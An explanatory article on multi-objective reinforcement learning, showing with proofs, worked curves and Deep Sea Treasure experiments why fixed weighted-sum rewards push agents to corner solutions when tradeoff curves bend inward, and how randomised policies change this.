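# How fixed weighted-sum rewards drive agents to extreme tradeoffs

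## What a weighted-sum reward is and what its weights are meant to do

A weighted-sum reward is a single number that a designer calculates by multiplying each of several measurements by a fixed weight and adding the results. Designers use it in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Typically, one term is for getting a job done and another is for avoiding damage along the way, and their relative weight sets how much damage a given amount of work is worth. Each thing the designer cares about and measures separately, such as task progress or harm avoided, is an *objective*. Researchers call adding objectives in this way *linear scalarization*, because the result is a scalar, or single number. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026), an introduction to the mathematics of step-by-step decisions,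 calls linear sums "by far the most popular" way of combining objectives in such problems.

### Agents, policies and returns

A robot that delivers parcels in an office building is an example of an *agent*. At each moment, it observes the state of its surroundings, such as where it is and what is in the corridor, and takes an action. It then receives a number, called the *reward*, along with the next state, and the loop repeats. *Introduction to Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that the agent learns through this loop by adjusting its behaviour to collect more total reward.

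The agent adjusts its *policy*, which OpenAI's *Part 1*, a primer on the field's key concepts, defines as the rule an agent uses to decide what actions to take. A *deterministic* policy always takes the same action in the same state. For example, a robot might always wait when it meets a trolley in the corridor. A *randomised* policy (usually called "stochastic" in the literature) chooses its action by chance, so the robot might wait seven times in ten and squeeze past the other three. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) covers both kinds by defining a policy as giving each action in each state a probability. The policy is deterministic when one action in each state has probability 1.

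The agent's aim is a high total over the whole run, and a single good moment counts for little. This total is the *return*. Most algorithms shrink later rewards by a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, so that the return is

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where r₀ is the reward at the first step, r₁ the reward at the next, and so on. With γ = 0.9, a parcel that arrives ten steps from now counts for about a third of a parcel that arrives immediately. Where chance plays a part, in the building or in the policy, the agent maximises the average return.

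### From several objectives to one number

If the designer cares about both parcels delivered and objects broken, every policy has two returns, one for each objective. When one policy delivers more parcels than another but also breaks more objects, neither is simply better. Hayes and colleagues explain that any two policies can be ranked by a single return, but with two returns many pairs of policies stay unranked until someone adds information about priorities. Standard learning algorithms need that ranking. *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Ambadkar, Panda and colleagues, 2026) describes ordinary reinforcement learning as maximising a single scalar reward.

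The weighted sum supplies that scalar:

reward = task − λ × harm

Some designers write reward = task + λ × safety instead. The two formulas are the same if safety is just harm with a minus sign. The number λ is called the *penalty weight*, and it is easiest to read as an exchange rate. If harm is counted in broken objects and the task in parcels delivered, λ = 4 means that one broken object cancels four deliveries. The value of λ has meaning only with its units, so a designer who starts recording damage in euros but leaves λ at 4 has changed the exchange rate.

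Hayes and colleagues instead give each objective its own positive weight, with the weights adding up to 1. Only the ratio of the weights affects the agent's choice, so weights of 0.2 on the task and 0.8 on safety are again equivalent to λ = 4.

The convenience of the method rests on a small piece of algebra. A designer can apply the weights at every step, to each reward as it arrives, or at the end, to the finished returns, and both routes lead to the same total:

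G(reward) = G(task) − λ × G(harm)

This holds as long as both objectives use the same γ, because discounting and averaging involve only multiplication and addition. The two-objective problem therefore becomes an ordinary one-objective problem, and any existing algorithm can run on it unchanged. Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, give this as the reason the weighted sum is simple to implement, and add that it may fail to capture the behaviour the designer intended. Curved formulas lack this convenience. If the designer wants the tenth broken object to count for more than the first, for example, the agent has to apply the formula to the accumulated return, because adding up the step-by-step scores no longer gives the score of the total. A designer can also set a required level for one objective, called a constraint, and maximise the other while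 meeting it, but that too requires additional methods.

### The weight as a dial

Designers don't know the right λ in advance, so they search for it. Hayes and colleagues illustrate the usual routine with a water reservoir that also generates electricity. The engineer sets a large penalty for floods, a positive reward for power output and a smaller penalty for each time step in which farmers go short of irrigation water. The agent learns from this reward, and the engineer looks at what it does, then adjusts the numbers and retrains the agent until its behaviour is acceptable.

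Designers follow this routine because they expect λ to work like a dial, though they seldom say so. At zero, the agent ignores damage. As λ rises, the agent gradually becomes more careful, until at very high settings it takes no risks at all. Every degree of caution in between has its own setting. On this view, a robot that breaks too much or hardly moves has the wrong λ, and patient tuning will find the right one.

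Part of this is correct, and it can be proved in a few lines. Raising λ never makes the best policy more harmful. Suppose policy A, with task return T and harm H, is best at some weight λ, and policy B, with returns T′ and H′, is best at a higher weight λ′. Then

T − λH ≥ T′ − λH′ and T′ − λ′H′ ≥ T − λ′H.

Adding the two inequalities cancels the task returns and leaves (λ′ − λ)(H − H′) ≥ 0. Since λ′ is larger than λ, H must be at least as large as H′. Raising the weight therefore never increases the penalized quantity, provided that the agent finds the best policy for its reward.

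The proof does not establish how large the steps are. Harm could stay the same over a wide range of weights and then fall all at once, and some degrees of caution might not be achievable with any weight. Hayes and colleagues give a milder warning that an engineer who wants to double the average output of a power station cannot just double the weight on output, since weights and outcomes may be related non-linearly. They also report a case in which tuning stopped too early. The task was to control the piston of a wet clutch, a part of a vehicle's transmission, so that it engaged quickly and smoothly. One team used a single reward and got acceptable results. A later team tried several formulas and settings for the same task and found better policies, which the first team could not have known about from its own agent's behaviour.

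Ambadkar and colleagues train one neural network that takes the weights as an input, so that a user can choose a tradeoff after training. They found that networks of this kind may behave in much the same way under different weights. They therefore add a term to the training objective that compares the network's action probabilities under two neighbouring sets of weights and penalises any mismatch between the difference in behaviour and the difference in weights. The term expresses the expectation that a change in the weights should bring a proportionate change in what the agent does. The need to add it suggests that training does not produce this proportionality by default, at least in networks of this type.

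### The tradeoff curve

Whether adjusting the weight changes the agent's behavior gradually depends on which outcomes the agent can reach. Suppose the delivery robot can choose from five policies, with these invented daily averages. The last three columns give parcels minus λ times breakages.

| Policy | Parcels delivered | Things broken | Score at λ = 1 | Score at λ = 4 | Score at λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
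| Parked | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Steady | 24 | 4 | 20 | 8 | −8 |
| Clumsy | 20 | 6 | 14 | −4 | −28 |
| Hurried | 28 | 7 | 21 | 0 | −28 |
| Rush | 42 | 10 | 32 | 2 | −38 |

Clumsy is a bad choice whatever the designer's priorities, because Steady delivers more and breaks less. The other four are *Pareto-optimal*, meaning that no alternative does better on one objective without doing worse on the other. The *tradeoff curve*, usually called the Pareto front, is the set of Pareto-optimal outcomes plotted with one objective on each axis. It is easiest to read when both axes run from bad to good, with harm avoided plotted instead of harm, so that the best imaginable outcome is at the top right.

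Parked and Rush are the two ends of the curve. Each is a *corner solution*, an outcome in which the agent gives up one objective entirely for the other. In Parked it makes no deliveries, and in Rush it takes no care. Steady and Hurried are *compromises*, Pareto-optimal outcomes between the ends.

A curve is *outward-bulging* if it runs above the straight line between its two ends, and *inward-bending* if it runs below that line. Parked, Steady and Rush by themselves form an outward-bulging curve, because at four breakages the line from Parked to Rush would give 16.8 parcels and Steady delivers 24. The stretch from Steady through Hurried to Rush bends inward, because at seven breakages the line from Steady to Rush would give 33 parcels and Hurried delivers only 28. Roughly, a compromise does better than a proportional mix of the two ends on an outward-bulging curve, and worse on an inward-bending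 one.

Most authors call these curves "convex" or "concave", but they use the two words in opposite senses. *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making* (Emmerich and Deutz, 2025) minimises all objectives and uses "convex" for the kind of curve that allows good compromises. Researchers who maximise rewards often use "convex" for that kind too, although on their plots it bulges away from the origin. Economists call a curve with that bulge concave because it is the graph of a concave function. "Inward-bending" and "outward-bulging" avoid the ambiguity as long as both axes run from bad to good.

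In the table, Rush scores highest at λ = 1, Steady at λ = 4 and Parked at λ = 8. Rush and Steady tie at λ = 3, and Steady and Parked tie at λ = 6. A *switching weight* is a weight at which two outcomes score the same, with one preferred below it and the other above it. Hurried never scores highest, because Rush beats it at every weight below about 4.7 and Steady beats it at every weight above about 1.3. With only five policies, some jumps between outcomes are inevitable as the weight changes. A real robot has an enormous number of policies, and the designer hopes that they fill the gaps. Whether a weight can select the policies in those gaps depends on the shape of the set of possible outcomes.

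The word "extreme" has two meanings in this subject. In everyday use, and in Emmerich and Deutz's discussion of weighted sums, extreme solutions are the ones at the ends of the curve, also called corner solutions. Here, an *extreme point* is any outcome that some weight can select. Parked and Rush are extreme points, but so is Steady, a moderate policy that every weight between 3 and 6 selects. So a weighted sum that always picks extreme points is limited to corner solutions only when no outcome between the ends is an extreme point.

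### Where the idea comes from

Engineers knew about the limits of weighted sums well before anyone trained an agent on one. One way to map out a tradeoff curve is to minimise a weighted sum repeatedly with different weights. In *A closer look at drawbacks of minimizing weighted sums of objectives*, Das and Dennis (1997) already called it "well-known" that this method finds points on all parts of the curve only when the curve is convex (in the sense that allows good compromises), and they gave a geometrical argument for why. Vamplew, Yearwood and colleagues (2008) brought the point to reinforcement learning in *On the limitations of scalarisation for multi-objective reinforcement learning of Pareto fronts*. They included three test problems whose tradeoff curves they knew in advance, so that researchers could check which outcomes an algorithm missed. Vamplew, Dazeley and colleagues (2018)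 then applied it to AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend, in *Human-aligned artificial intelligence is a multiobjective problem*. They observed that the ethical, legal and safety frameworks then on offer all require a decision-maker to consider several factors that may conflict. They argued that maximising one expected utility gives too little support for this, and proposed keeping the objectives separate and choosing between actions by a non-linear rule.

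David Silver and three other researchers proposed in 2021 that maximising reward is enough to produce intelligence in general, and remarked that a scalar reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives. In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) agreed that it can, but replied that some parts of a tradeoff curve contain optimal outcomes that no linear weighting will favour. Weighted sums are still widely used. Shah and Jeewa (2025), in *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL*, compared algorithms on test problems with discrete actions and also concluded that functions that combine the objectives into one number often fail to trace the tradeoff curve accurately.

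## Why maximising a weighted sum selects extremes

Some compromises will never be chosen by the agent, whatever weight the designer sets, and the reason is geometric. We can plot each outcome the agent can reach as a point, with its task value T on the horizontal axis and its safety value S on the vertical axis, where higher is better on both. The agent maximises the score T + λS, where the designer chooses the weight λ. Points with equal scores lie on a straight line, and the agent chooses the outcome that this line touches last as it moves towards higher scores.

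### Sliding a line across the outcomes

Different outcomes can earn the same score. At λ = 2, the outcomes (T = 6, S = 2), (T = 4, S = 3) and (T = 2, S = 4) all score 10. Every outcome that scores 10 lies on the straight line T + 2S = 10, and the outcomes that score 11 lie on a parallel line further up and to the right. For a general λ, the lines have a slope of −1/λ. An agent moving along one of them gives up λ units of task for each unit of safety it gains, and its score stays the same.

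Outcomes with the same score lie on a straight line, and the score rises as that line slides up and to the right without turning. The best outcome is the last one the line touches before it moves clear of all the plotted outcomes. Changing λ turns the line. When λ is small, the line is steep and last touches the outcomes far to the right, where the agent gets most of the task done. When λ is large, the line is nearly flat and last touches them near the top, where the agent is safest.

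On an outward-bulging curve, the point of contact moves along the curve as the line turns, so every point on the curve is best at some weight. Where the curve bends inward, the line can touch either edge of the hollow, or both at once, but never the inside, so no weight makes the outcomes inside the hollow best. As λ changes, the point of contact jumps from one edge to the other, and the agent's behaviour changes just as abruptly.

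### A proof for two objectives

Suppose the agent can reach three outcomes, A, B and C, and C lies below the straight line from A to B. Directly above C, on that line, is a point M with the same task value as C and more safety. Because M is on the line between A and B, it is a weighted average of them:

M = pA + (1 − p)B, for some p between 0 and 1.

The score involves only multiplication by fixed numbers and addition, so the score of M is the same average of the other two scores:

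score(M) = p × score(A) + (1 − p) × score(B).

M's score is an average of A's and B's scores, so at least one of A and B scores as high as M. When λ is positive, M scores higher than C by λ times its extra safety, so A or B also scores higher than C. When λ = 0, only task value counts, and either A or B has a higher task value than C.

M is only a step in the calculation. The agent may have no policy that produces it, although a policy that chose randomly between A and B would produce it on average. Which of A and B scores higher depends on λ. Changing λ to narrow A's lead over C widens B's lead, and vice versa. At least one of them always scores higher than C, so tuning λ can't make C the best choice.

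With three objectives, the line becomes a plane, and the average may need three outcomes instead of two. The rest of the argument is the same.

### The switching weight

If A is the outcome with more task and B the one with more safety, they tie when T_A + λS_A = T_B + λS_B. Solving for λ gives the switching weight:

λ* = (T_A − T_B) / (S_B − S_A)

λ* is the amount of task reward the agent gives up for each unit of safety it gains by moving from A to B. When the weight on safety is below λ*, the added safety doesn't make up for the lost task reward, so the agent chooses A. Above λ*, it chooses B.

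The formula gives a test of whether an intermediate outcome is ever best. An outcome is the single best over some range of weights only if, as the weight rises, it overtakes every riskier outcome before any safer one overtakes it. In the delivery robot's table, Steady passes this test and Hurried fails it, because Hurried's range would have to start at 4.7 and end at 1.3.

### Three curves worked through

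When an agent's policies produce a continuous curve of outcomes, whether its behaviour changes smoothly with the weight depends on how that curve bends. Three simple curves illustrate this. In each, T and S run from 0 to 1 and the score is T + λS.

Take S = 1 − T², which bulges outward. The score is T + λ(1 − T²), and its slope with respect to T is 1 − 2λT. The slope is zero at

T = 1/(2λ).

The second derivative is −2λ, which is negative, so this point is a maximum. For λ up to 1/2, the formula gives a T of 1 or more, and the agent does the whole task with no safety. Above 1/2, raising the weight slightly moves the optimum along the curve and makes the agent slightly safer. At λ = 1, for example, the agent chooses T = 0.5 and S = 0.75. Here the weight gives designers the gradual control they hope for, although a badly chosen weight can still put the agent close to one end of the curve.

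If S = 1 − T, the curve is a straight line and the score simplifies to λ + (1 − λ)T. The score rises with T when λ is below 1, so the agent chooses T = 1, and falls with T when λ is above 1, so the agent chooses T = 0. At λ = 1, every outcome on the curve scores 1, so the agent chooses a compromise only if the algorithm happens to break the tie that way.

The curve S = (1 − T)² bends inward. Its score is T + λ(1 − T)², with slope 1 − 2λ(1 − T). For λ above 1/2 there is again a point between the ends where the slope is zero, at

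T = 1 − 1/(2λ).

This time the second derivative is 2λ, which is positive, so the point where the derivative is zero is a minimum. It is the worst tradeoff on the curve, and the best one must be at an end. Full task performance scores 1 and full safety scores λ, so the agent chooses T = 1 when λ < 1 and T = 0 when λ > 1.

The compromise (0.5, 0.25) on this curve scores 0.5 + 0.25λ. It beats the full-task end only if λ is above 2 and the full-safety end only if λ is below 2/3, so no λ lets it beat both. At λ = 1, where both ends score 1, the compromise scores 0.75, the lowest score on the curve.

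The optimum (T, S) at several weights:

| λ | S = 1 − T² (bulges outward) | S = 1 − T (straight) | S = (1 − T)² (bends inward) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| 0.9 | (0.56, 0.69) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| 1.1 | (0.45, 0.79) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| 2 | (0.25, 0.94) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| 5 | (0.10, 0.99) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |

The last two columns are identical, so a designer who sees an agent flip from one end of the curve to the other can't tell from this alone whether the curve is straight or bends inward. A curve with a very slight outward bulge could also look the same, because the weights that select its compromises would all lie in a narrow range around the flip, where a coarse search would miss them.

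A real tradeoff curve can bulge outward in one part and bend inward in another, in which case maximising a weighted sum can select some of the points in the middle but not all of them. On the delivery robot's curve, for example, some weights select Steady but none selects Hurried. The choice narrows to the two ends only when every point between them lies below the line joining them.

The 2018 paper by Vamplew and colleagues on human-aligned AI uses a care robot to illustrate the problem. Three of the robot's possible actions, a3, a4 and a5, are not the best choice under any weighting of its objectives. If the people responsible for the robot decided that a4 was right, they could not make the robot choose it by adjusting the weights. They would have to change the form of the reward.

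### Deep Sea Treasure

Vamplew and colleagues (2008) argued that scalarisation has "fundamental limitations" as a way of finding Pareto-optimal policies. They also designed Deep Sea Treasure, a small game that has become a standard test of this claim. In *A Review of the Deep Sea Treasure problem*, Cassimon, Eyckerman and colleagues (2021) describe a submarine that starts at the top left of a 10 by 11 grid and moves one square at a time. Each step subtracts 1 from the score on the time objective. Ten treasures lie on the seabed, with the more valuable ones further away, and the run ends when the submarine reaches one. In the original game, the shortest route to each treasure is Pareto-optimal, so the game has ten known optimal tradeoffs.

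*Latent-Conditioned Policy Gradient for Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) lists the original treasure values. The third column of the table below gives the value a treasure would need to reach the straight line between the two ends. The last two columns give the returns when the agent discounts later rewards at γ = 0.9.

| Treasure | Steps | Value needed to reach the line | Discounted treasure | Discounted step cost |
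|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 3 | 14.7 | 1.62 | 2.71 |
| 3 | 5 | 28.3 | 1.97 | 4.10 |
| 5 | 7 | 42.0 | 2.66 | 5.22 |
| 8 | 8 | 48.8 | 3.83 | 5.70 |
| 16 | 9 | 55.7 | 6.89 | 6.13 |
| 24 | 13 | 83.0 | 6.78 | 7.46 |
| 50 | 14 | 89.8 | 12.71 | 7.71 |
| 74 | 17 | 110.3 | 13.71 | 8.33 |
| 124 | 19 | 124 | 18.61 | 8.65 |

All eight treasures in the middle fall far short of the line. By the proof above, an agent that maximises treasure − λ × steps will never settle on any of them. It will go for either the 124 or the 1, and the switching weight between the two is

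λ* = (124 − 1) / (19 − 1) = 123/18 ≈ 6.8 treasure units per step.

Raising λ from 6.8 to 6.9 changes the best policy from travelling 19 steps for the largest treasure to taking one step for the smallest. With a discount factor of 0.9, the same formula puts the switch at λ = (18.61 − 1) / (8.65 − 1), or about 2.3.

The 16 and the 50 both stick out a little from their immediate neighbours, so this tradeoff curve isn't quite concave throughout, although authors usually describe it that way. A weighted sum still won't be highest at either point, because both are well below the straight line between the curve's two ends.

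### What agents learned in the game

Van Moffaert, Drugan and Nowé (2013), in *Scalarized Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, ran the game at a discount of 0.9 with eleven pairs of weights, from all the weight on treasure to all of it on time in steps of 0.1. Their agents used Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of the return from each action in each state. They kept a separate estimate for each objective and combined the two when choosing an action. With the weighted sum, the first seven settings all led to one end of the curve and the last four to the other.

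The behaviour also changed between the seventh and eighth settings, as the calculation predicts. The seventh setting puts 0.6 on time and 0.4 on treasure, so λ is 1.5. The eighth puts 0.7 and 0.3 on them, so λ is about 2.33. The predicted switching weight of 2.30 is between these values. Without discounting, the switch would have been at 6.8, two settings later.

In another experiment, Van Moffaert and colleagues chose weights of 0.4 on time and 0.6 on treasure to focus on compromises. The weighted-sum agent went to the 124 treasure every time. Weights that look balanced don't produce a balanced outcome if no compromise is an extreme point.

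Chebyshev scalarisation, a nonlinear alternative to the weighted sum, sets a target slightly better than the best value seen so far on each objective. It measures how far an action falls short of each target, multiplies each shortfall by a weight and judges the action by the largest result. Agents using this rule found eight of the ten treasures over the same range of weights as the weighted sum, so they had enough training to learn most of the compromises.

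Later experiments on the original treasure values gave the same result for the weighted sum:

- Van Moffaert and Nowé (2014), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning using Sets of Pareto Dominating Policies*, tried ten evenly spaced weights. From iteration 200 onwards, their weighted-sum agents reached only the 1 and the 124. They also introduced Pareto Q-learning, which stores a set of undominated pairs of returns for each action instead of a single number, and it found all ten tradeoffs.
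- *gTLO* (2022) replaced the table of estimates with a neural network that saw the game as an image. Over ten runs of 250,000 steps each, the linear version converged to the two ends. The nonlinear method that the paper proposes found the whole curve, with rare exceptions.
- Shah and Jeewa returned to Q-learning in November 2025, with eleven weight settings, 400,000 steps of training for each and ten repetitions. The weighted sum found 2 of the 10 solutions, the two ends. Chebyshev scalarisation found 3 and Pareto Q-learning found 9.

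In Shah and Jeewa's test, Pareto Q-learning missed only the treasure of 24, which isn't Pareto-optimal at their discount of 0.9, although they count it as such. The table shows that the treasure of 16 is worth slightly more after discounting (6.89 against 6.78) and takes fewer steps, so Pareto Q-learning had found every Pareto-optimal solution. Discounting probably also explains why Van Moffaert and colleagues' Chebyshev agents almost never went for the 24 in the 2013 experiments, which used the same discount, though their paper attributes this to the spacing of the weights.

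The Chebyshev results are less stable, with 8 solutions in 2013 and 3 in 2025 on what looks like nearly the same test. Van Moffaert and Nowé note that the rule isn't guaranteed to find the best policy in this kind of learning, because nonlinear scores don't add up from step to step. The experiments give good reason to expect a weighted sum to fail on this curve, but much less reason to trust the Chebyshev rule as a replacement.

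Shah and Jeewa also noticed that their agents found other treasures during training and then lost them again. They suspect that scalarisation functions are biased towards certain regions. A simpler explanation for the weighted sum is that an agent collects the best treasure it has found until it discovers the 124 and learns a reliable route to it, then switches because the 124 gives a higher weighted sum. In their tuning runs, longer training led the weighted-sum agents to deeper treasures. A moderate policy in this game can therefore mean that training isn't finished, and a designer who stopped early might mistake it for the result of a well-chosen weight.

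Some standard performance measures hide the problem. The hypervolume, for example, is the area between the outcomes an algorithm finds and a fixed bad reference point. Shah and Jeewa's weighted sum scored 777.66 on it, against 801.84 for the complete curve. It reached 97% of the maximum while missing every compromise, because the 124 treasure alone accounts for most of the area. In Van Moffaert and colleagues' experiments, the weighted sum scored best on a measure of how well solutions are spread out. They traced this to the measure's reliance on the two ends of the curve, and described those solutions as the least interesting to a user.

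### The same game with other treasure values

If the shape of the curve makes the weighted sum select extremes, changing the shape should fix the problem. Researchers have often changed it, usually for convenience, by altering the treasure values and keeping the rules of the game. One common alternative set rises quickly at first, from 0.7 to 8.2 and then 11.5, and slowly towards the end, where the last four treasures are worth 19.6, 20.3, 22.4 and 23.7. On the original map, each extra step therefore adds much more value among the first few treasures than among the last few. The switching weight between neighbouring treasures falls from 3.75 for the nearest pair to 0.65 for the furthest, without rising in between. When the agent doesn't discount, every treasure except the 20.3 is best over some range of weights. The 20.3 lies exactly on the line between its neighbours, so it can only tie.

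*A Distributional View on Multi-Objective Policy Optimization* (2020) tested a weighted sum on a version with these values, using a deep-learning algorithm called MPO, and found eight of the ten solutions. Every run ended on the tradeoff curve, and all but three found the best policy for their weights. According to the paper, a better choice of weights should find all ten. Without discounting, the 22.4 treasure is best only for λ between 0.65 and 0.70, so a search in larger steps can easily miss it. Trying more weights can solve this problem, but it would not have helped on the original values.

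*Dynamic Weights in Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) redrew the map so that changing the weights would call for many different policies. The original game has only two policies in its *convex coverage set*, the set of policies needed to have a best one for every weighting. The new map was designed so that, with a discount of 0.95, each treasure is the best target for roughly a tenth of the possible weights.

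The version of the game used affects how to interpret other results. The Farama Foundation's *Deep-Sea-Treasure* page, which documents the game in a widely used software library, lists the outward-bulging version as the default, and users must select the inward-bending one. Cassimon and colleagues warn that the treasure values also differ between publications. An experiment in which a weighted sum does well on "Deep Sea Treasure" may therefore provide no evidence about how it handles inward bends.

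Cassimon and colleagues also show how simple the game is. The submarine can visit only 60 squares and has four moves, so a learning algorithm needs a table of just 240 entries, and nothing happens by chance. They conclude that the game isn't always representative of practical problems. Its simplicity makes the geometry easier to check, because a researcher can calculate every outcome in advance. But the game's designers chose the treasure values, so the game isn't evidence of how often an inward bend occurs in practice.

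### Curves with a mixed shape

On two larger test problems, weighted sums found more than the extreme tradeoffs. One is Mountain Car, in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. In the version Van Moffaert and colleagues used, the three objectives are to save time, accelerate seldom and reverse seldom. The 470 Pareto-optimal policies form a tradeoff surface that bulges outward in some regions and bends inward in others. From 64 weightings, the weighted sum found 25 different tradeoffs, clustered in the outward-bulging regions, while Chebyshev scalarisation found 38, in regions of both kinds. With some weightings that put less than 0.2 on time, neither method got the car out of the valley within the 500-step limit. Van Moffaert and colleagues reason that these weightings reward the agent almost entirely for using the controls as little as possible.

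Shah and Jeewa ran a second test in a game called Four-Room, in which the agent collects coloured shapes on its way to a goal. The game has three objectives, and nobody knows the true set of best tradeoffs. Here the weighted sum did better than Chebyshev scalarisation, a nonlinear method. According to the paper's text, it found 14 solutions from 64 weight settings and Chebyshev found 11, but the results table lists 12 and 9. Its hypervolume was also larger, at 71.38 against 49. Many of its solutions centred on collecting red circles, but Shah and Jeewa report that it also found some with high rewards on all three objectives.

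This fits the theory, under which maximising a weighted sum rules out only outcomes that lie below a line or plane joining others. Four-Room presumably has plenty of extreme points between its ends, but no one can check how many compromises both methods missed without the true tradeoff surface. Pareto Q-learning might have shown how many, but the game has too many states for it. The result is still a good reason not to assume that weighted sums are the weaker method everywhere.

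### Gradient descent on an inward-bending curve

The limitation belongs to the score itself, so it should appear outside reinforcement learning as well. Lin, Zhen and colleagues (2019), in *Pareto Multi-Task Learning*, tested it with gradient descent, the method that trains neural networks by changing their numbers in small steps that reduce an error, or loss. Their test problem has no agent and no environment, only a list of d numbers, x₁ to x_d, and two losses to make as small as possible:

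f₁ = 1 − exp(−Σ(xᵢ − 1/√d)²)

f₂ = 1 − exp(−Σ(xᵢ + 1/√d)²)

Each loss is zero at its own target point and climbs towards 1 with distance from it. The two targets are two units apart. At either target, one loss is 0 and the other is about 0.98, so the midpoint of the line between these two outcomes would have both losses at 0.49. But at the point halfway between the targets, both losses are actually about 0.63. The compromise is worse than the line on both counts, which makes this an inward-bending curve once the axes run from bad to good. (Lin and colleagues call it concave.)

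With equal weights, the two losses add up to about 1.26 at the halfway point and 0.98 at either target. The sum peaks at the halfway point between the targets, so a slight nudge sends gradient descent towards one or the other. In 100 runs, the weighted sum produced only extreme solutions. Gradient descent could reach the compromises when it wasn't minimising a fixed weighted sum. An earlier method that balances the two losses during training ended in the middle of the tradeoff curve in all ten of its runs, and Lin and colleagues' own method spread its ten solutions along the curve.

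An agent that learns in small steps can get stuck at the worse extreme, which the sliding line doesn't show. On the curve S = (1 − T)², with λ = 2, full safety scores 2 and full task scores only 1. The lowest score between them is at T = 0.75, so an agent that starts at T = 0.8 and makes only small improvements will climb to T = 1. If a designer trained an agent at a low λ, then raised λ past the switching weight and continued training from the same policy, the agent might not change at all. It would need a larger jump or a fresh start to reach full safety.

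Lin and colleagues' paper also has an example on real data in which changing the weights shifted the tradeoff gradually. A neural network estimated the position and orientation of a camera on a moving car from the camera's images. As the weight on position rose from 0.25 to 0.5 to 0.75, the position error fell from 9.9 to 7.8 to 7.6 metres, while the orientation error rose from 2.2 to 2.3 to 2.6 degrees.

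## When tradeoffs bend inward, and what randomised behaviour changes

A tradeoff curve bends inward when moderate caution gives up a disproportionate amount of work or prevents disproportionately little harm. Suppose a delivery robot causes most of its breakages by being in the corridor, because people step back from it and drop things. Halving its speed prevents only a quarter of the harm, while parking the robot prevents all of it. If T is the robot's speed as a fraction of its maximum and S is the fraction of harm it avoids, its options (T, S) include (1, 0), (0.5, 0.25) and (0, 1). All three lie on the curve S = (1 − T)², where no weight makes a compromise the best choice.

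Now suppose the harm comes from collisions and grows with the square of the speed, as the energy of an impact does. Halving the speed then removes three quarters of the harm. The tradeoff curve is S = 1 − T², which bulges outward, so a suitable weight selects half speed. The robot slows down in both cases, so a designer can't infer the curve's shape from a list of actions without knowing how the harm responds to them.

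### Where inward bends come from

Sometimes the agent has few options. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) describes a mining company that can send its equipment to one of three sites. One site has only the first mineral, another has only the second, and the third has both but less in total. With invented yields of (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4), the third site falls short of (5, 5), the halfway point between the other two, so no prices make it the most profitable. The owner might still prefer it, for example to supply two kinds of customer.

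The curve can also bend inward when being careful requires a fixed setup time. Suppose a robot can make 40 deliveries a day. To avoid breakages, it must first recalibrate its sensors, which takes as long as ten deliveries, and each breakage it then avoids takes as long as one more. At one extreme it makes 40 deliveries and avoids no breakages, and at the other it makes no deliveries and avoids 30. Halfway between them is 20 deliveries and 15 breakages avoided. But a robot that avoids 15 breakages has time for only 15 deliveries, because recalibration takes the same time whether it avoids 15 breakages or 30.

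A threshold can make a tradeoff curve bend inward in one part and outward in another. *It's a matter of timescale* (Mertens, Alegre and colleagues, 2026) considers workers who handle toxic substances. The harm typically rises slowly at low doses, then steeply, and then levels off. The paper's formula for a single day gives a worker a score near 1 at low doses, 0.5 at a dose of 25 and near 0 at high doses. Cutting the dose from 50 to 35 raises the score by less than 0.01, but cutting it from 35 to 20 adds about 0.92. If output is proportional to exposure, the curve bends inward at doses above 25 and outward at doses below 25. A weighted sum can select a compromise on the safe side of the threshold, but never a dose of 35. If the threshold is close to zero exposure, even that compromise gives up most of the output.

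In other tasks, the benefits grow faster the more the agent commits to one objective. A robot that makes deliveries all day learns the building, and one that inspects equipment all day gets quicker at spotting faults. If output grows with the square of the hours, half a day on each job yields only a quarter of a full day's output on each. Similarly, in Deep Sea Treasure, the last two steps to the bottom raise the treasure's value from 74 to 124.

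### What an agent can achieve by randomising

All these examples assume that the agent settles on one way of behaving. Suppose instead that the robot in the corridor tosses a fair coin each morning and spends the day either at full speed or parked. Its average result is (0.5, 0.5), the same output as at half speed with twice the safety. With a suitably biased coin, its average can be any other point on the straight line between the two ends, so the hollow in the curve seems to disappear. In Deep Sea Treasure, a submarine that tosses a fair coin to choose between the treasures worth 124 and 1 averages 62.5 in treasure and 10 steps, which beats the treasure of 50 at 14 steps on both objectives.

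The main objection to the claim that weighted sums miss compromises is that, for average returns, every Pareto-optimal policy is optimal for some weights. Lu, Herman and Yu (2023) proved this in general in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning: Convexity, Stationarity and Pareto Optimality*, by showing that the set of average returns an agent can achieve is convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points. They wrote that researchers had believed otherwise for more than a decade, and concluded that something other than the weighted sum stops algorithms from finding these policies.

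Their proof assumes finite numbers of states and actions, bounded rewards and an endless run with discounting. The policies may randomise, but their action probabilities depend only on the current state. Lu and colleagues also cite an older way to reach the result, which uses the share of discounted time that an agent spends taking each action in each state. An objective's return is a weighted sum of these shares. If we average the shares of two policies, a third policy can produce those averaged shares by choosing each action in proportion to its averaged share in that state. The robot can therefore randomise as it goes and get the same average returns as if it had tossed a coin at the start of the day to choose between the two policies.

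*How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2024) showed that in finite problems with discounting, the set is a polytope, a shape with flat sides and a finite number of corners. Deterministic policies produce all the corners. The proof also assumes that a run has some chance of starting in any state. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proved that the set is also a polytope when runs have a fixed length, and stressed that this depends on allowing randomised policies.

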